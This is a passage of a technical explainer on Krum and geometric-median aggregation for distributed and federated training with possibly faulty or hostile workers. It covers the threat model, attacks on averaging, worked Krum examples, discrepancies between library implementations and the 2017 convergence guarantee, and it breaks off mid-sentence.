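# Krum and geometric-median aggregation of gradients from untrusted workers

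## Training on gradients from workers that may be faulty

When many machines train one machine-learning model together, some may send wrong or hostile gradients. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so a single bad machine can shift the average to any value. Krum and the geometric median are alternative rules for combining gradients when some machines may be faulty. Krum, introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), keeps the one gradient closest to its neighbours. The geometric median, an older idea from statistics, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

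### One round of training

A model has d parameters, which together form a vector x. A loss function Q measures how badly the model does on the training data with those parameters, and training is the search for an x where the loss is low. The gradient ∇Q(x) is a vector of d numbers that give the slope of Q along each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Blanchard and colleagues were already writing in 2017 about models where d reaches hundreds of billions.

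The exact gradient takes a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate: draw one training example z at random, compute the gradient of the loss ℓ on that example alone, and update

x ← x − γ · ∇ℓ(x; z),

where γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The estimate is right on average but noisy. A mini-batch reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of b randomly drawn examples before each step.

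Those b gradients do not depend on one another, so different machines can compute them at the same time. In the arrangement that Blanchard and colleagues analyse, one machine, the parameter server, holds x, and n others, the workers, compute. Training runs in synchronous rounds. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker i draws a mini-batch, computes its gradient estimate Vᵢ and sends it back. The server then turns the n vectors into a single one with a function F, the aggregation rule, and takes the step

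xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The server is assumed to be reliable. It waits for every worker and treats one that sends nothing as having sent the zero vector. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) instead removes such a worker, since in a synchronous system only a faulty worker sends nothing.

In a data centre, the workers usually belong to whoever is training the model. In federated learning, they belong to outsiders and hold their own data, as with the phones of an app's users. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each client takes several gradient steps on its private data and uploads the resulting model, and the server averages the uploads. The server is then combining changes to a model instead of single gradients, but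 the aggregation problem is the same. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for pretraining language models over the internet on consumer devices. Anyone can contribute a device, and owners may connect or withdraw theirs without warning.

### What a Byzantine worker may do

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where Lamport, Shostak and Pease used it in 1982 for components that may behave in any way. Blanchard and colleagues define a Byzantine worker as one that may send any vector. It has full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers propose in the same round, and it may collude with other Byzantine workers. Few real attackers would have all this knowledge and freedom, but a guarantee against such an opponent also covers every weaker one.

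Data poisoning is a weaker attack in which a worker follows the procedure correctly but on training data corrupted beforehand, so it can send only gradients computed from some dataset. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that, for convex loss functions, Byzantine workers can do strictly more harm than poisoned ones to a model's performance on unseen data.

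The definition covers accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets as causes, along with deliberate attacks. Another cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip with a latent defect returns a wrong result without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during the training of Gemini.

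Ma and colleagues also measured what these faults do to gradients. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks with a healthy one and ran identical training on both. In a single step, the error in the gradient never exceeded about 5 percent of the length of the correct gradient. Over many steps, the parameters still drifted away from those on the healthy machine, and in later fine-tuning some of the faulty machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, a few of which ruined the model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) likewise found both short-lived spikes and lasting divergence, and *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the faults with the largest immediate effect are not necessarily the most harmful. This is a problem for any rule that looks for vectors far from the rest, because an error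 of 5 percent may well be smaller than the ordinary differences between honest gradients.

Krum, like many such rules, requires its operator to set in advance the number of Byzantine workers it should withstand, called the fault parameter, f. The operator does not know the actual fault count, q, which is the number of Byzantine workers present. The literature often uses one letter for both, which obscures the choice of whether to assume q = f. Boudou and colleagues note that fewer than f workers may be misbehaving and then analyse the worst case, q = f. Liu and colleagues point out that the server cannot in general distinguish that case from one with fewer faults. With n = 20 workers and f = 4, the guarantee covers runs with anywhere from zero to four Byzantine workers. With q = 5 it no longer holds, and Chen and colleagues showed that the error can then be arbitrarily large.

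### Averages and other linear rules

Against an average, q = 1 is enough. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule of the form

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

with fixed non-zero weights, of which the average is the case where each weight equals 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. The worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

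Substituting this into the formula for F completes the proof, because the last term cancels the honest workers' contributions and leaves U.

In a simple example, a server averages one-coordinate gradients from five workers. Four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which add up to 4. The fifth is an attacker who wants the average to be −3, a long step in the wrong direction, and so sends 5 × (−3) − 4 = −19. The server computes (4 − 19)/5 = −3.

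An attacker must know the other vectors to make the average exactly U, but without knowing them it can still do nearly as much damage. Adding n·W to an honest gradient shifts the average by exactly W, whatever the other workers send. Weighting the workers unequally doesn't prevent this either. The server could give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker to exclude.

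### Checking the work by repeating it

The server could verify the gradients by recomputing all of them, but it would then be doing the whole job itself and wouldn't need the workers. The classical method in distributed computing is to have every machine perform the same operations and compare the results. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of applying it here. In the first, all the workers receive the same data and each carries out the full computation, which loses the gain from having n machines. In the second, the workers only agree on an update that one of them has proposed, so they can't check that it came from real data.

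Each gradient can be computed by several workers rather than all of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) showed in *DRACO* that workers must compute each gradient at least 2f + 1 times on average for the server to recover the exact sum of the gradients whatever f workers send. In one scheme that attains this bound, the server splits the workers into groups of 2f + 1, gives every member of a group the same work, and takes a majority vote within each group, where at least f + 1 members are honest. Protection against one Byzantine worker triples the computation, and protection against ten multiplies it by 21. The trained model is identical to the one that fault-free training would have produced, which neither Krum nor the geometric median guarantees.

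Some variants require less computation. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023) has the main node recompute only a few gradients, which it identifies with the help of a little extra communication. For accidental faults, Altenbernd and colleagues flagged suspicious updates and recomputed only the most recent step, which worked on language models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. An operator who owns the machines and the data therefore has alternatives to a robust aggregation rule, and they may be the better choice for occasional hardware errors.

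Recomputing a step on the same machine can correct a temporary hardware fault, but a hostile worker would send the same false result again. To check a hostile worker by repeating its work, a second machine needs access to the same training examples. In federated learning, the examples stay on the client's device, which *RSA* (2018) raises as a problem for schemes that move data between workers. The server therefore has little information beyond the n vectors it receives from the workers.

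### Honest gradients also differ

Even so, the task would be easy if all honest workers sent the same vector. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) remark in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that when f is below n/2, n − f identical vectors form a majority, and any reasonable rule would return their common value. In practice, each worker draws its own mini-batch, so its gradient carries sampling noise. Averaging over b examples divides the standard deviation of this noise by √b. Sampling noise is the only source of disagreement among honest workers in the 2017 analysis of Krum, which assumes that they all draw from the same data, so their vectors scatter around the true gradient.

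Workers that hold different data disagree for a reason that no batch size removes. This is heterogeneity. Write Qᵢ for the loss on worker i's own data and Q for the average of the honest workers' losses. The mean squared distance between an honest gradient and ∇Q is then

σ²/b + ζ²,

where σ² is the variance that comes from drawing a single example and ζ² is the mean squared distance between the workers' own exact gradients ∇Qᵢ and ∇Q. (The two parts simply add because the sampling noise averages to zero for each worker.) Suppose σ² = 100 and ζ² = 4. A batch of one example gives 104, a batch of 100 gives 5, and a batch of 10,000 gives 4.01. From there on, more computation buys almost nothing.

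*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an extreme example in which every worker is honest. About half of the workers hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, so the mean is close to 0 but no worker sends a value near it. A rule that selects the most typical worker's value must therefore return +1 or −1, even though neither is typical of the whole group.

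Differences in workers' data make outliers hard to interpret. A phone whose owner writes in a language that few other users share will send a gradient far from the rest, and a server that discards it loses the only data of that kind. A Byzantine worker can also send a vector that lies among the honest gradients, so its distance from the others does not expose it. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are distributed across workers as a cause of Byzantine behaviour, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues treat a worker with unusual data as honest, so the same vector may be classified differently under the two definitions.

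### The need for an honest majority

If half or more of the workers are Byzantine, no deterministic rule that uses only the received vectors can guarantee a bounded error. Liu and colleagues prove this for two workers, one of them Byzantine. Their proof concerns the points that minimise each worker's loss, but it also applies directly to gradients. Suppose a rule guaranteed an output within a distance ε of the honest worker's vector. The Byzantine worker can send a vector more than 2ε away from the honest one. Either vector could be the honest one, and a deterministic rule returns the same output in both cases. No point lies within ε of both vectors, so the guarantee fails in one of the two cases. This holds for every ε, so the error has no upper limit.

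The same argument applies with more workers if half of them send one vector and half send another. A Byzantine majority can mislead the aggregation even more easily, because its members can behave exactly like honest workers training on different data, and a rule that favors the larger group will favor them. Bareilles and colleagues state the corresponding condition on the preset number f: a rule's worst-case error, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, can be finite only if n − 2f > 0.

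A server that has its own trustworthy data can avoid this limit by testing each vector against that data. *RSA* cites a scheme of this type that can learn even with a single honest worker, but adds that such data may not be available. Chen, Zhang and Huang mention a further problem in federated learning, which is used partly to keep the clients' data away from the server. Data good enough to test the vectors may resemble the data the clients hold.

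## Computing Krum scores and selecting a gradient

A server without trusted data can still compare the n vectors with one another. Krum does this by combining two simpler rules. One selects the vector closest to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. The other finds the tightest group of n − f vectors. This rule resists collusion but takes far too long to compute.

### The vector closest to all the others

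The average of n vectors is the point in space with the smallest total squared distance to them, and a single attacker can place that point anywhere. Suppose the server instead considers only the vectors it has received, and selects the vector U among them that minimises

Σᵢ ‖U − Vᵢ‖²,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A remote vector now seems to disqualify itself, because it is far from everything else. Blanchard and colleagues considered this rule before Krum and found that it withstands one Byzantine worker but not two.

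The reason is an identity. Write V̄ for the average of all n vectors. Then, for any U,

Σᵢ ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖².

The last sum is the same for every candidate, so the rule selects the received vector closest to the average. This gives little protection when attackers can move the average.

An attacker working alone can't exploit this very far. If its vector B is at distance R from the honest workers' average, the overall average is R/n from the honest average and (n − 1)R/n from B. An honest vector at distance r from the honest average is at most r + R/n from the overall average. B can be selected only if (n − 1)R/n is at most r + R/n, which means R is at most r · n/(n − 2). With seven workers, B can be at most 1.4 times as far from the honest average as the most central honest gradient is.

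Two attackers can work together by having one send the vector B that they want the server to use and the other send (n − 1)B − H, where H is the sum of the honest vectors. This makes the average exactly B, as in the attack on plain averaging, so no vector can be closer to the average than B. With more than two attackers, one can send B while the others together move the average to B.

This attack works because the distances are squared. Blanchard and colleagues describe the failing rule in their introduction as minimising the sum of distances, but their construction uses the average, which minimises the sum of squared distances. The medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total unsquared distance to the others, does not fail in this way. It stays within a bounded distance of the honest vectors as long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine.

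### The tightest group of vectors

The sum of squares fails because every vector contributes to it, however remote. The server could instead look for a large group of vectors that are close together. If f is set correctly, at least n − f of the vectors are honest, so the server could examine every subset of n − f vectors and find the one with the smallest diameter, where a subset's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members.

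Some subset consists entirely of honest vectors, so the selected subset is at least as tight as that one. It also contains at least n − 2f honest vectors, since at most f of its members can be Byzantine. Any Byzantine vector in the selected subset therefore lies close to an honest one. The ByzFL software library's documentation page *Minimum Diameter Averaging (MDA)* defines a rule that averages the members of this subset.

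The number of subsets makes this approach impractical for large n. With n = 20 and f = 4 there are 4,845, which a server can manage, but with n = 100 and f = 20 there are more than 10²⁰. Blanchard and colleagues rejected the approach because its computation time grows exponentially. *Aggregators*, the documentation of a software library also named Krum, lists the rule as "Brute".

### The Krum score

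Krum selects one of the received vectors, as does the rule that two colluders defeat. Like the subset search, it measures closeness only within a group, but each vector's group is its n − f − 2 nearest other vectors, so the server doesn't have to search through subsets. Krum is named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

The Krum score of worker i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ, not counting Vᵢ itself. A low score means that many other vectors lie nearby. The server computes and uses the scores as follows:

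1. For every pair of workers, subtract one gradient from the other, square the d differences and add them up. This gives n(n − 1)/2 squared distances, since the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i.
2. For each worker, sort its n − 1 squared distances from smallest to largest.
3. Add up the first n − f − 2 of them to get the worker's score.
4. Find the worker with the lowest score. If several workers tie, take the one with the smallest index.
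5. Return that worker's gradient unchanged and use it in the update.

The server has to wait for all the vectors before it can score any of them, because each vector's score depends on the others. Calculating the pairwise distances takes most of the computing time.

Krum scores depend only on the differences between vectors, so adding the same vector to all n of them does not change the scores. In federated learning, where every client starts the round from the same model, the server therefore selects the same client whether it applies Krum to the uploaded models or to the clients' changes to the starting model.

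### An example with seven workers

In this example, each gradient has a single coordinate, n = 7 and f = 2. The five honest workers send 5, 9, 10, 12 and 14, whose mean is 10. The two Byzantine workers are set up to make the server use −10. One sends −10, and the other sends 6 × (−10) − 50 = −110, which makes the average of all seven gradients −10. Krum scores each gradient using its 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

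| Worker | Value sent | Total squared distance to all others | Three nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 5 | 13,621 | 9, 10, 12 | 16 + 25 + 49 = 90 |
| 2 (honest) | 9 | 14,573 | 10, 12, 5 | 1 + 9 + 16 = 26 |
| 3 (honest) | 10 | 14,846 | 9, 12, 14 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 |
| 4 (honest) | 12 | 15,434 | 10, 14, 9 | 4 + 4 + 9 = **17** |
| 5 (honest) | 14 | 16,078 | 12, 10, 9 | 4 + 16 + 25 = 45 |
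| 6 (Byzantine) | −10 | **12,046** | 5, 9, 10 | 225 + 361 + 400 = 986 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | −110 | 82,046 | −10, 5, 9 | 10,000 + 13,225 + 14,161 = 37,386 |

The total squared distance is smallest for −10, so the rule that counts all distances gives the attackers what they want. Even among the honest values it favours 5, the one nearest to the attackers. (With unsquared distances the totals are 200 for −10 and 151 for 9, and the medoid is 9.)

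Krum returns 12. The value −110 dominates every total in the third column, but it is not among the three nearest values of any other worker, so it affects only its own score. A more ambitious attack would not help either. If the attackers wanted −1,000, the helper would have to send −6,050, and the honest scores would not change.

This holds more generally. For each honest vector there are n − f − 1 other honest vectors, more than its score counts, so the distances between honest vectors set an upper bound on its score. Byzantine vectors can lower the score by moving closer but can never raise it above that bound. A Byzantine vector can have at most f − 1 other Byzantine vectors among its neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of them must be honest, which is two in the example. If both attackers sent −10, each would have one neighbour at distance zero, but its score would still be 0 + 225 +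 361 = 586.

Attackers can do better by sending values close to the honest gradients. If both attackers send 5, the same value as worker 1, the three workers at 5 each have a score of 0 + 0 + 16 = 16. This is lower than worker 4's score of 17, so Krum returns 5. The plain average of the seven values would be about 8.6, much closer to the honest mean of 10. Krum removes the influence of distant vectors, but an attacker can still steer its choice within the range of the honest gradients, and Krum can then do worse than the average.

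### Why n − f − 2 neighbours, and how many workers that requires

A worker's score covers the n − f − 2 nearest of the other n − 1 workers, leaving out f + 1. At most f of these can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour counted. If a Byzantine vector is among an honest worker's counted neighbours, its distance from that worker therefore can't exceed the distance between some pair of honest gradients. For worker 1 in the table, the score leaves out 14, −10 and −110. The honest value, 14, is 9 away, and the farthest neighbour counted is 7 away. Blanchard and colleagues use this fact to bound the harm that Byzantine neighbours can do.

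El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain why the score uses n − f − 2 neighbours. An honest worker can rely on n − f − 1 other honest workers. The rule subtracts one more so that an honest gradient always remains outside the neighbourhood as a reference for comparison.

The extra subtraction isn't strictly necessary for this step. Suppose a score counted n − f − 1 neighbours and left out only f. If one of the counted neighbours is Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the f vectors left out are Byzantine, so at least one is still honest. If no counted neighbour is Byzantine, there is no Byzantine distance to bound.

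Blanchard and colleagues also require n > 2f + 2, which is equivalent to n − f − 2 > f, so each score includes more neighbours than there can be Byzantine workers. Since n is a whole number, many papers write the condition as n ≥ 2f + 3. Krum therefore needs at least five workers to withstand one Byzantine worker, seven to withstand two, and 23 to withstand ten.

An honest majority is not enough for this version of the rule. With n = 2f + 1, each score uses f − 1 neighbours. If the f Byzantine workers all send the same vector, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero and so a score of zero. The rule then selects their vector, however far it is from the honest ones, unless some honest workers also happen to send identical vectors.

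With n = 2f + 2 this trick no longer works, because each Byzantine vector's score must include the distance to at least one honest neighbour. The 2017 proof still fails there because it divides by n − 2f − 2, which is zero. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be relaxed.

### The output is one worker's gradient

In the example, Krum returns 12 although one worker sent 10, which is exactly the honest mean. The three nearest neighbours of 12 are at distances 2, 2 and 3, while those of 10 are at distances 1, 2 and 4. Summing the squared distances gives 12 a score of 17 and 10 a score of 21, and Krum selects the lowest score. The score measures how close a vector is to its nearest neighbours, and the vector with the closest neighbours need not be at the centre of the honest gradients.

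When Krum selects an honest gradient, it keeps all of that gradient's sampling noise, which averaging across the workers would have reduced. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this could multiply the number of training steps by as much as n, the number of workers, when no worker is Byzantine. With 20 honest workers, the server could need up to 20 times as many steps as with plain averaging, because it discards 19 of the 20 gradients in every round.

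When a model has many parameters, Krum can hardly pick an unusually accurate gradient, because the honest workers' gradients all have errors of nearly the same size. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every coordinate, the squared length of the error varies between these workers with a relative standard deviation of √(2/d), where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters this is about 0.14 percent, so even the best of 20 gradients is almost as noisy as the rest. The server can reduce the noise by having workers use larger batches or by averaging several low-scoring gradients.

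Because Krum selects a single vector, a small change in one worker's value can also make the output jump. Suppose worker 5, which is honest, sends 15.5 instead of 14 in the example. The score of 12 rises to 4 + 9 + 12.25 = 25.25, which is still the lowest, so Krum outputs 12. If worker 5 sends 15.7, the score of 12 becomes 26.69, and the output drops to 9, whose score is still 26.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that if no vector is longer than C, a change in one user's contribution can, in the worst case, move Krum's output by 2C, the greatest possible distance between two such vectors. The same paper finds placements of the clients for which the geometric median moves just as far. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) lists discontinuity among the obstacles to running robust selection rules without a central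 server. Two machines with slightly different copies of the same gradients could select different workers.

### Variants in papers and software

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* still uses the original definition, with n − f − 2 neighbours. Other papers use each vector's n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself at distance zero, which leaves n − f − 1 others, one more than in the original. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) adopted this form in *Fixing by Mixing* and called it a slight adaptation of Krum, since it discards the f furthest vectors instead of f + 1. It requires only n > 2f, because even with n = 2f + 1 each Byzantine vector must have an honest neighbour. Chen and colleagues also use n − f neighbours, as does *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*.

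Bareilles and colleagues also count the vector itself among n − f neighbours. They describe their definition as equivalent to the 2017 one, but the original counts one neighbour fewer. The confusion may come from the introductions to the 2017 paper and its short version, *Brief Announcement* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, which loosely describe Krum as choosing the vector closest to its n − f neighbours. The exact number appears only in the formal definition.

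A programmer could also read "n − f neighbours" as n − f others, leaving out the vector itself. With the seven values from the example, each of the three readings gives a different output:

| Other vectors counted | Number in the example | Lowest score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − f − 2 (original) | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| n − f − 1 (n − f with the vector itself) | 4 | 46 | 10 |
| n − f (without the vector itself) | 5 | 396 | 5 |

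With four neighbours, each honest worker's score covers only the other four honest workers. By the identity given earlier, the lowest score then belongs to 10, the honest value closest to the honest mean. With five neighbours, each honest score must also include a Byzantine value. The nearer one, −10, raises every honest score, but it raises the score of 5 least, and Krum selects 5 as a result. The middle version is not always more accurate than the original, but a guarantee proved for one version may not hold for code that implements another.

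Some programs also use the distances differently. A function in FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py* adds up the n − f smallest stored distances without squaring them. Unsquared distances give less weight to the farthest neighbour than squared ones do. With three neighbours in the example, 10 and 12 would tie at 7, and 10 would be selected because its index is smaller.

Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* makes the opposite error by squaring the distances twice, in two separate functions, so the scores are sums of fourth powers. The example still gives 12, but other data can produce a different winner. A vector with neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 4 beats one with neighbours at 3, 3 and 3 when the distances are squared (18 against 27), but loses to it with fourth powers (258 against 243). The code also accepts n = 2f + 2, which the 2017 condition excludes.

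The federated-learning framework Flower computes scores from squared distances to n − f − 2 neighbours, as Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) shows. But its fault parameter f is zero by default. With f = 0 in the example, each score uses 7 − 0 − 2 = 5 neighbours, and the output is 5 instead of 12.

Flower's selection function also doesn't check that n > 2f + 2. It sets n to the number of valid replies in the round, so n can fall during training. If an operator sets f = 2 for seven clients and two honest ones fail to reply, the code computes each score from one neighbour. Two Byzantine clients that send identical models then score zero. An operator can prevent this by checking the number of replies before every aggregation and skipping the round if there are too few.

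A program's "Krum" aggregator may not implement Krum. P2PFL, another library for federated learning, documents its Krum aggregator as selecting the model with the smallest sum of distances to all other models, and its constructor has no setting for f. This is the rule that two colluders defeat if the distances are squared, and the medoid if they are not. The seven values provide a quick test for any implementation, since the 2017 rule must return 12 when f = 2 and one gradient is selected.

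## Checking whether Krum's guarantee applies

A correct implementation of Krum can still return a bad gradient. The risk depends on how much the honest gradients scatter relative to the length of the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues proved a formal guarantee based on this comparison in 2017. Later work evaluates Krum differently and gives operators much better numbers to check against.

### The 2017 guarantee

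Write g for the true gradient ∇Q(x) at the current parameters, and G for the gradient an honest worker sends, a random vector whose mean is g. The honest workers draw independently from the same distribution, and the other f workers are Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues call an aggregation rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever those f workers send:

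(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0;

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of G whose orders add up to r.

Here E denotes the average over the random draws, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. Condition (i) therefore keeps the expected output less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. It holds with sin α = r/‖g‖ if E F is within a distance r of g, where r is less than ‖g‖, because every vector that close to g has a scalar product with g of at least (‖g‖ − r) · ‖g‖.

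Condition (i) constrains only the average output, so a rule could meet it and still swing between enormous outputs in opposite directions. Condition (ii) excludes this by bounding the output's moments. For r = 2, the bound might be a constant times E‖G‖² plus another constant times (E‖G‖)². Convergence proofs for SGD need such bounds because each step has a finite length, and a few huge steps could undo many good ones.

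The guarantee is modest because it allows single rounds to move the model in the wrong direction and does not require the rule to reduce noise. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, point out that a hypothetical rule that always returned one honest worker's gradient would satisfy it.

### The condition on the noise

Krum has this property, according to Blanchard and colleagues, if n > 2f + 2 and

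η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where

η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

In this formula, dσ² is the mean squared distance between an honest gradient and g. So √d · σ is the standard deviation of the whole vector, and σ is the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. (Earlier, σ² was the variance of the whole vector for a single training example.) The angle α is given by sin α = η · √d · σ / ‖g‖, so less noise gives a smaller angle.

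The factor η depends only on n and f. With 20 workers it is 6.5 for f = 1, 9.5 for f = 4, 14.4 for f = 6 and 28.4 for f = 8, the largest f that the rule permits. It grows like √n if f is fixed, and like n if f is a fixed share of the workers. Going from 20 workers with f = 6 to 200 with f = 60 raises η from 14.4 to 115. Taken literally, the guarantee would require far more accurate gradients in a larger system with the same proportion of attackers. This requirement comes from the proof, and nothing in the way Krum works suggests it.

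### Why a Byzantine vector cannot win from far away

The proof compares the selected vector with the average of its honest neighbours. Two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², because each contributes noise of dσ². If Krum selects an honest gradient, that gradient's neighbours are the vectors closest to it, so their expected mean squared distance from it is at most 2dσ².

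The harder case is a Byzantine winner, B. Its score is no higher than the score of any honest worker i. Splitting both scores into honest and Byzantine neighbours gives

(B to its honest neighbours) + (B to its Byzantine neighbours) ≤ (i to its honest neighbours) + (i to its Byzantine neighbours),

where each bracket is a sum of squared distances. The second bracket on the left can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a limit on how far B is from its honest neighbours. The first bracket on the right contains only distances between honest gradients.

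Attackers could inflate the limit only through the last bracket. As explained earlier, worker i's score always leaves out an honest gradient at least as far away as any neighbour it counts. Blanchard and colleagues therefore replace each Byzantine distance with the distance to that omitted gradient. The right-hand side then contains only distances between honest gradients, which the attackers can't control. B has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, so dividing by that number limits its mean squared distance from them.

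The constants in the bound are loose. The honest gradient that worker i leaves out depends on the draw, so the proof replaces the squared distance to that gradient with the sum of squared distances to all n − f − 1 other honest workers' gradients. It then adds up the bounds for every possible winner, although only one worker wins each round. With n = 7 and f = 2, the five honest candidates contribute 5 and the two Byzantine ones contribute 2 × (3 + 8) = 22, so η² = 2 × (5 + 22) = 54. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would suffice.

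The argument also has a gap, because it relies on the average of the winner's honest neighbours having expectation g. That holds for a group of workers fixed in advance, but Krum's neighbours depend on the values drawn. Suppose n = 20 and f = 6, and each honest gradient is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so that g = 1. If the Byzantine workers all send 0, Krum almost always selects a 0 surrounded by other 0s, and the neighbours average 0 instead of 1. The theorem still holds, because the newer analysis reaches a stronger bound without this step.

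### Checking seven workers and twenty

The five honest values in the earlier example were 5, 9, 10, 12 and 14. We take their mean, 10, as the true gradient and their standard deviation, about 3.03, as the noise. With η = √54 ≈ 7.35, the left-hand side of the condition is 22.3, more than twice the gradient's length of 10. The condition therefore fails, even though Krum chose 12, which is a good gradient. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still return a good gradient when it fails.

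Larger batches can fix this. Since the noise falls with the square root of the batch size, reducing 22.3 to 10 takes batches about five times larger. But at five times, sin α is still 0.997, and the guarantee only ensures that the expected output is above 0.03, when the true gradient is 10. Batches 20 times larger would raise that lower bound to about 5. An operator should therefore check the angle as well as whether the inequality holds.

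For n = 20 and f = 6, where η is 14.4, the standard deviation of an honest gradient must stay below 7 percent of the true gradient's length. The condition is much looser for the rule that averages the tightest group of n − f vectors, though that rule has to search through subsets to find the group. Guerraoui and colleagues give its factor as √8 · f/(n − f), which is 1.21 here, so the standard deviation can be up to 82 percent of the true gradient's length.

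The server can't reliably estimate the noise from the n received vectors, since up to f of them may be false. A trusted machine with the same kind of data can estimate it instead. It computes K mini-batch gradients at the same parameters and takes their mean. The sum of their squared distances from that mean, divided by K − 1, estimates dσ². The squared length of the mean overstates ‖g‖² by dσ²/K on average, so the operator subtracts that amount. The correction matters when K is small, because noise alone can then make the mean long even if the true gradient is close to zero.

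El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, estimated the ratio of noise to gradient length for several batch sizes over the first 100 steps of training. Krum's condition on this ratio is usually easiest to meet early in training, when gradients tend to be long. A run that meets it then may fail later, so the measurement needs repeating.

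### Near a minimum the condition fails

At a minimum the true gradient is zero, so any noise makes the condition fail. Larger batches let the condition hold closer to the minimum but can't stop it from failing there. Preventing that would require the noise to vanish at the minimum, which happens only if every training example's gradient is zero there, as when a model fits all its data exactly.

This limits the convergence theorem that Blanchard and colleagues built on the guarantee. The theorem has five assumptions:

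- The loss Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- The learning rates γₜ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with γₜ = 1/t. The steps then shrink, but not so fast that training stops early.
- Honest gradients are right on average, and their second to fourth moments grow no faster than the matching power of ‖x‖.
- One angle α below 90 degrees satisfies η · √d · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α at every x.
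- Far from the origin, the gradient does not vanish and points sufficiently close to the direction of x, so that steps against it bring the parameters back.

Under these assumptions, the gradients ∇Q(xₜ) converge to zero with probability one. But the fourth assumption must hold at every x, including the minimum, where it holds only if the gradients have no noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem more cautiously, as showing that training reaches a basin where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · √d · σ and the loss is almost flat. Inside the basin, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

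El Mhamdi and colleagues compare robust aggregation to voting. If the honest majority's gradients look like random noise, the majority does not agree on anything, and a coordinated minority controls the result.

The basin where Krum's guarantee does not apply can be large. If n = 20, f = 6 and each honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1, the 2017 analysis guarantees progress only while the true gradient is longer than 14.4. Making the batches 100 times larger reduces this threshold to 1.44. The loss can still be high when the gradient is below the threshold, because the gradient also vanishes at saddle points and on plateaus.

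Four years later, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) formalized the basin in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. They require the noise condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. They prove that, over T rounds, the smallest expected value of ‖∇Q‖² is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like (ln T)/√T. This bound applies to the best round, so the final model could be worse, and the server does not know which round was best.

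### What privacy noise does to the condition

Some workers add noise on purpose. In differentially private training, each worker perturbs its gradient so that the server can learn very little about any single training example. The usual method limits the gradient to a length of at most C and then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

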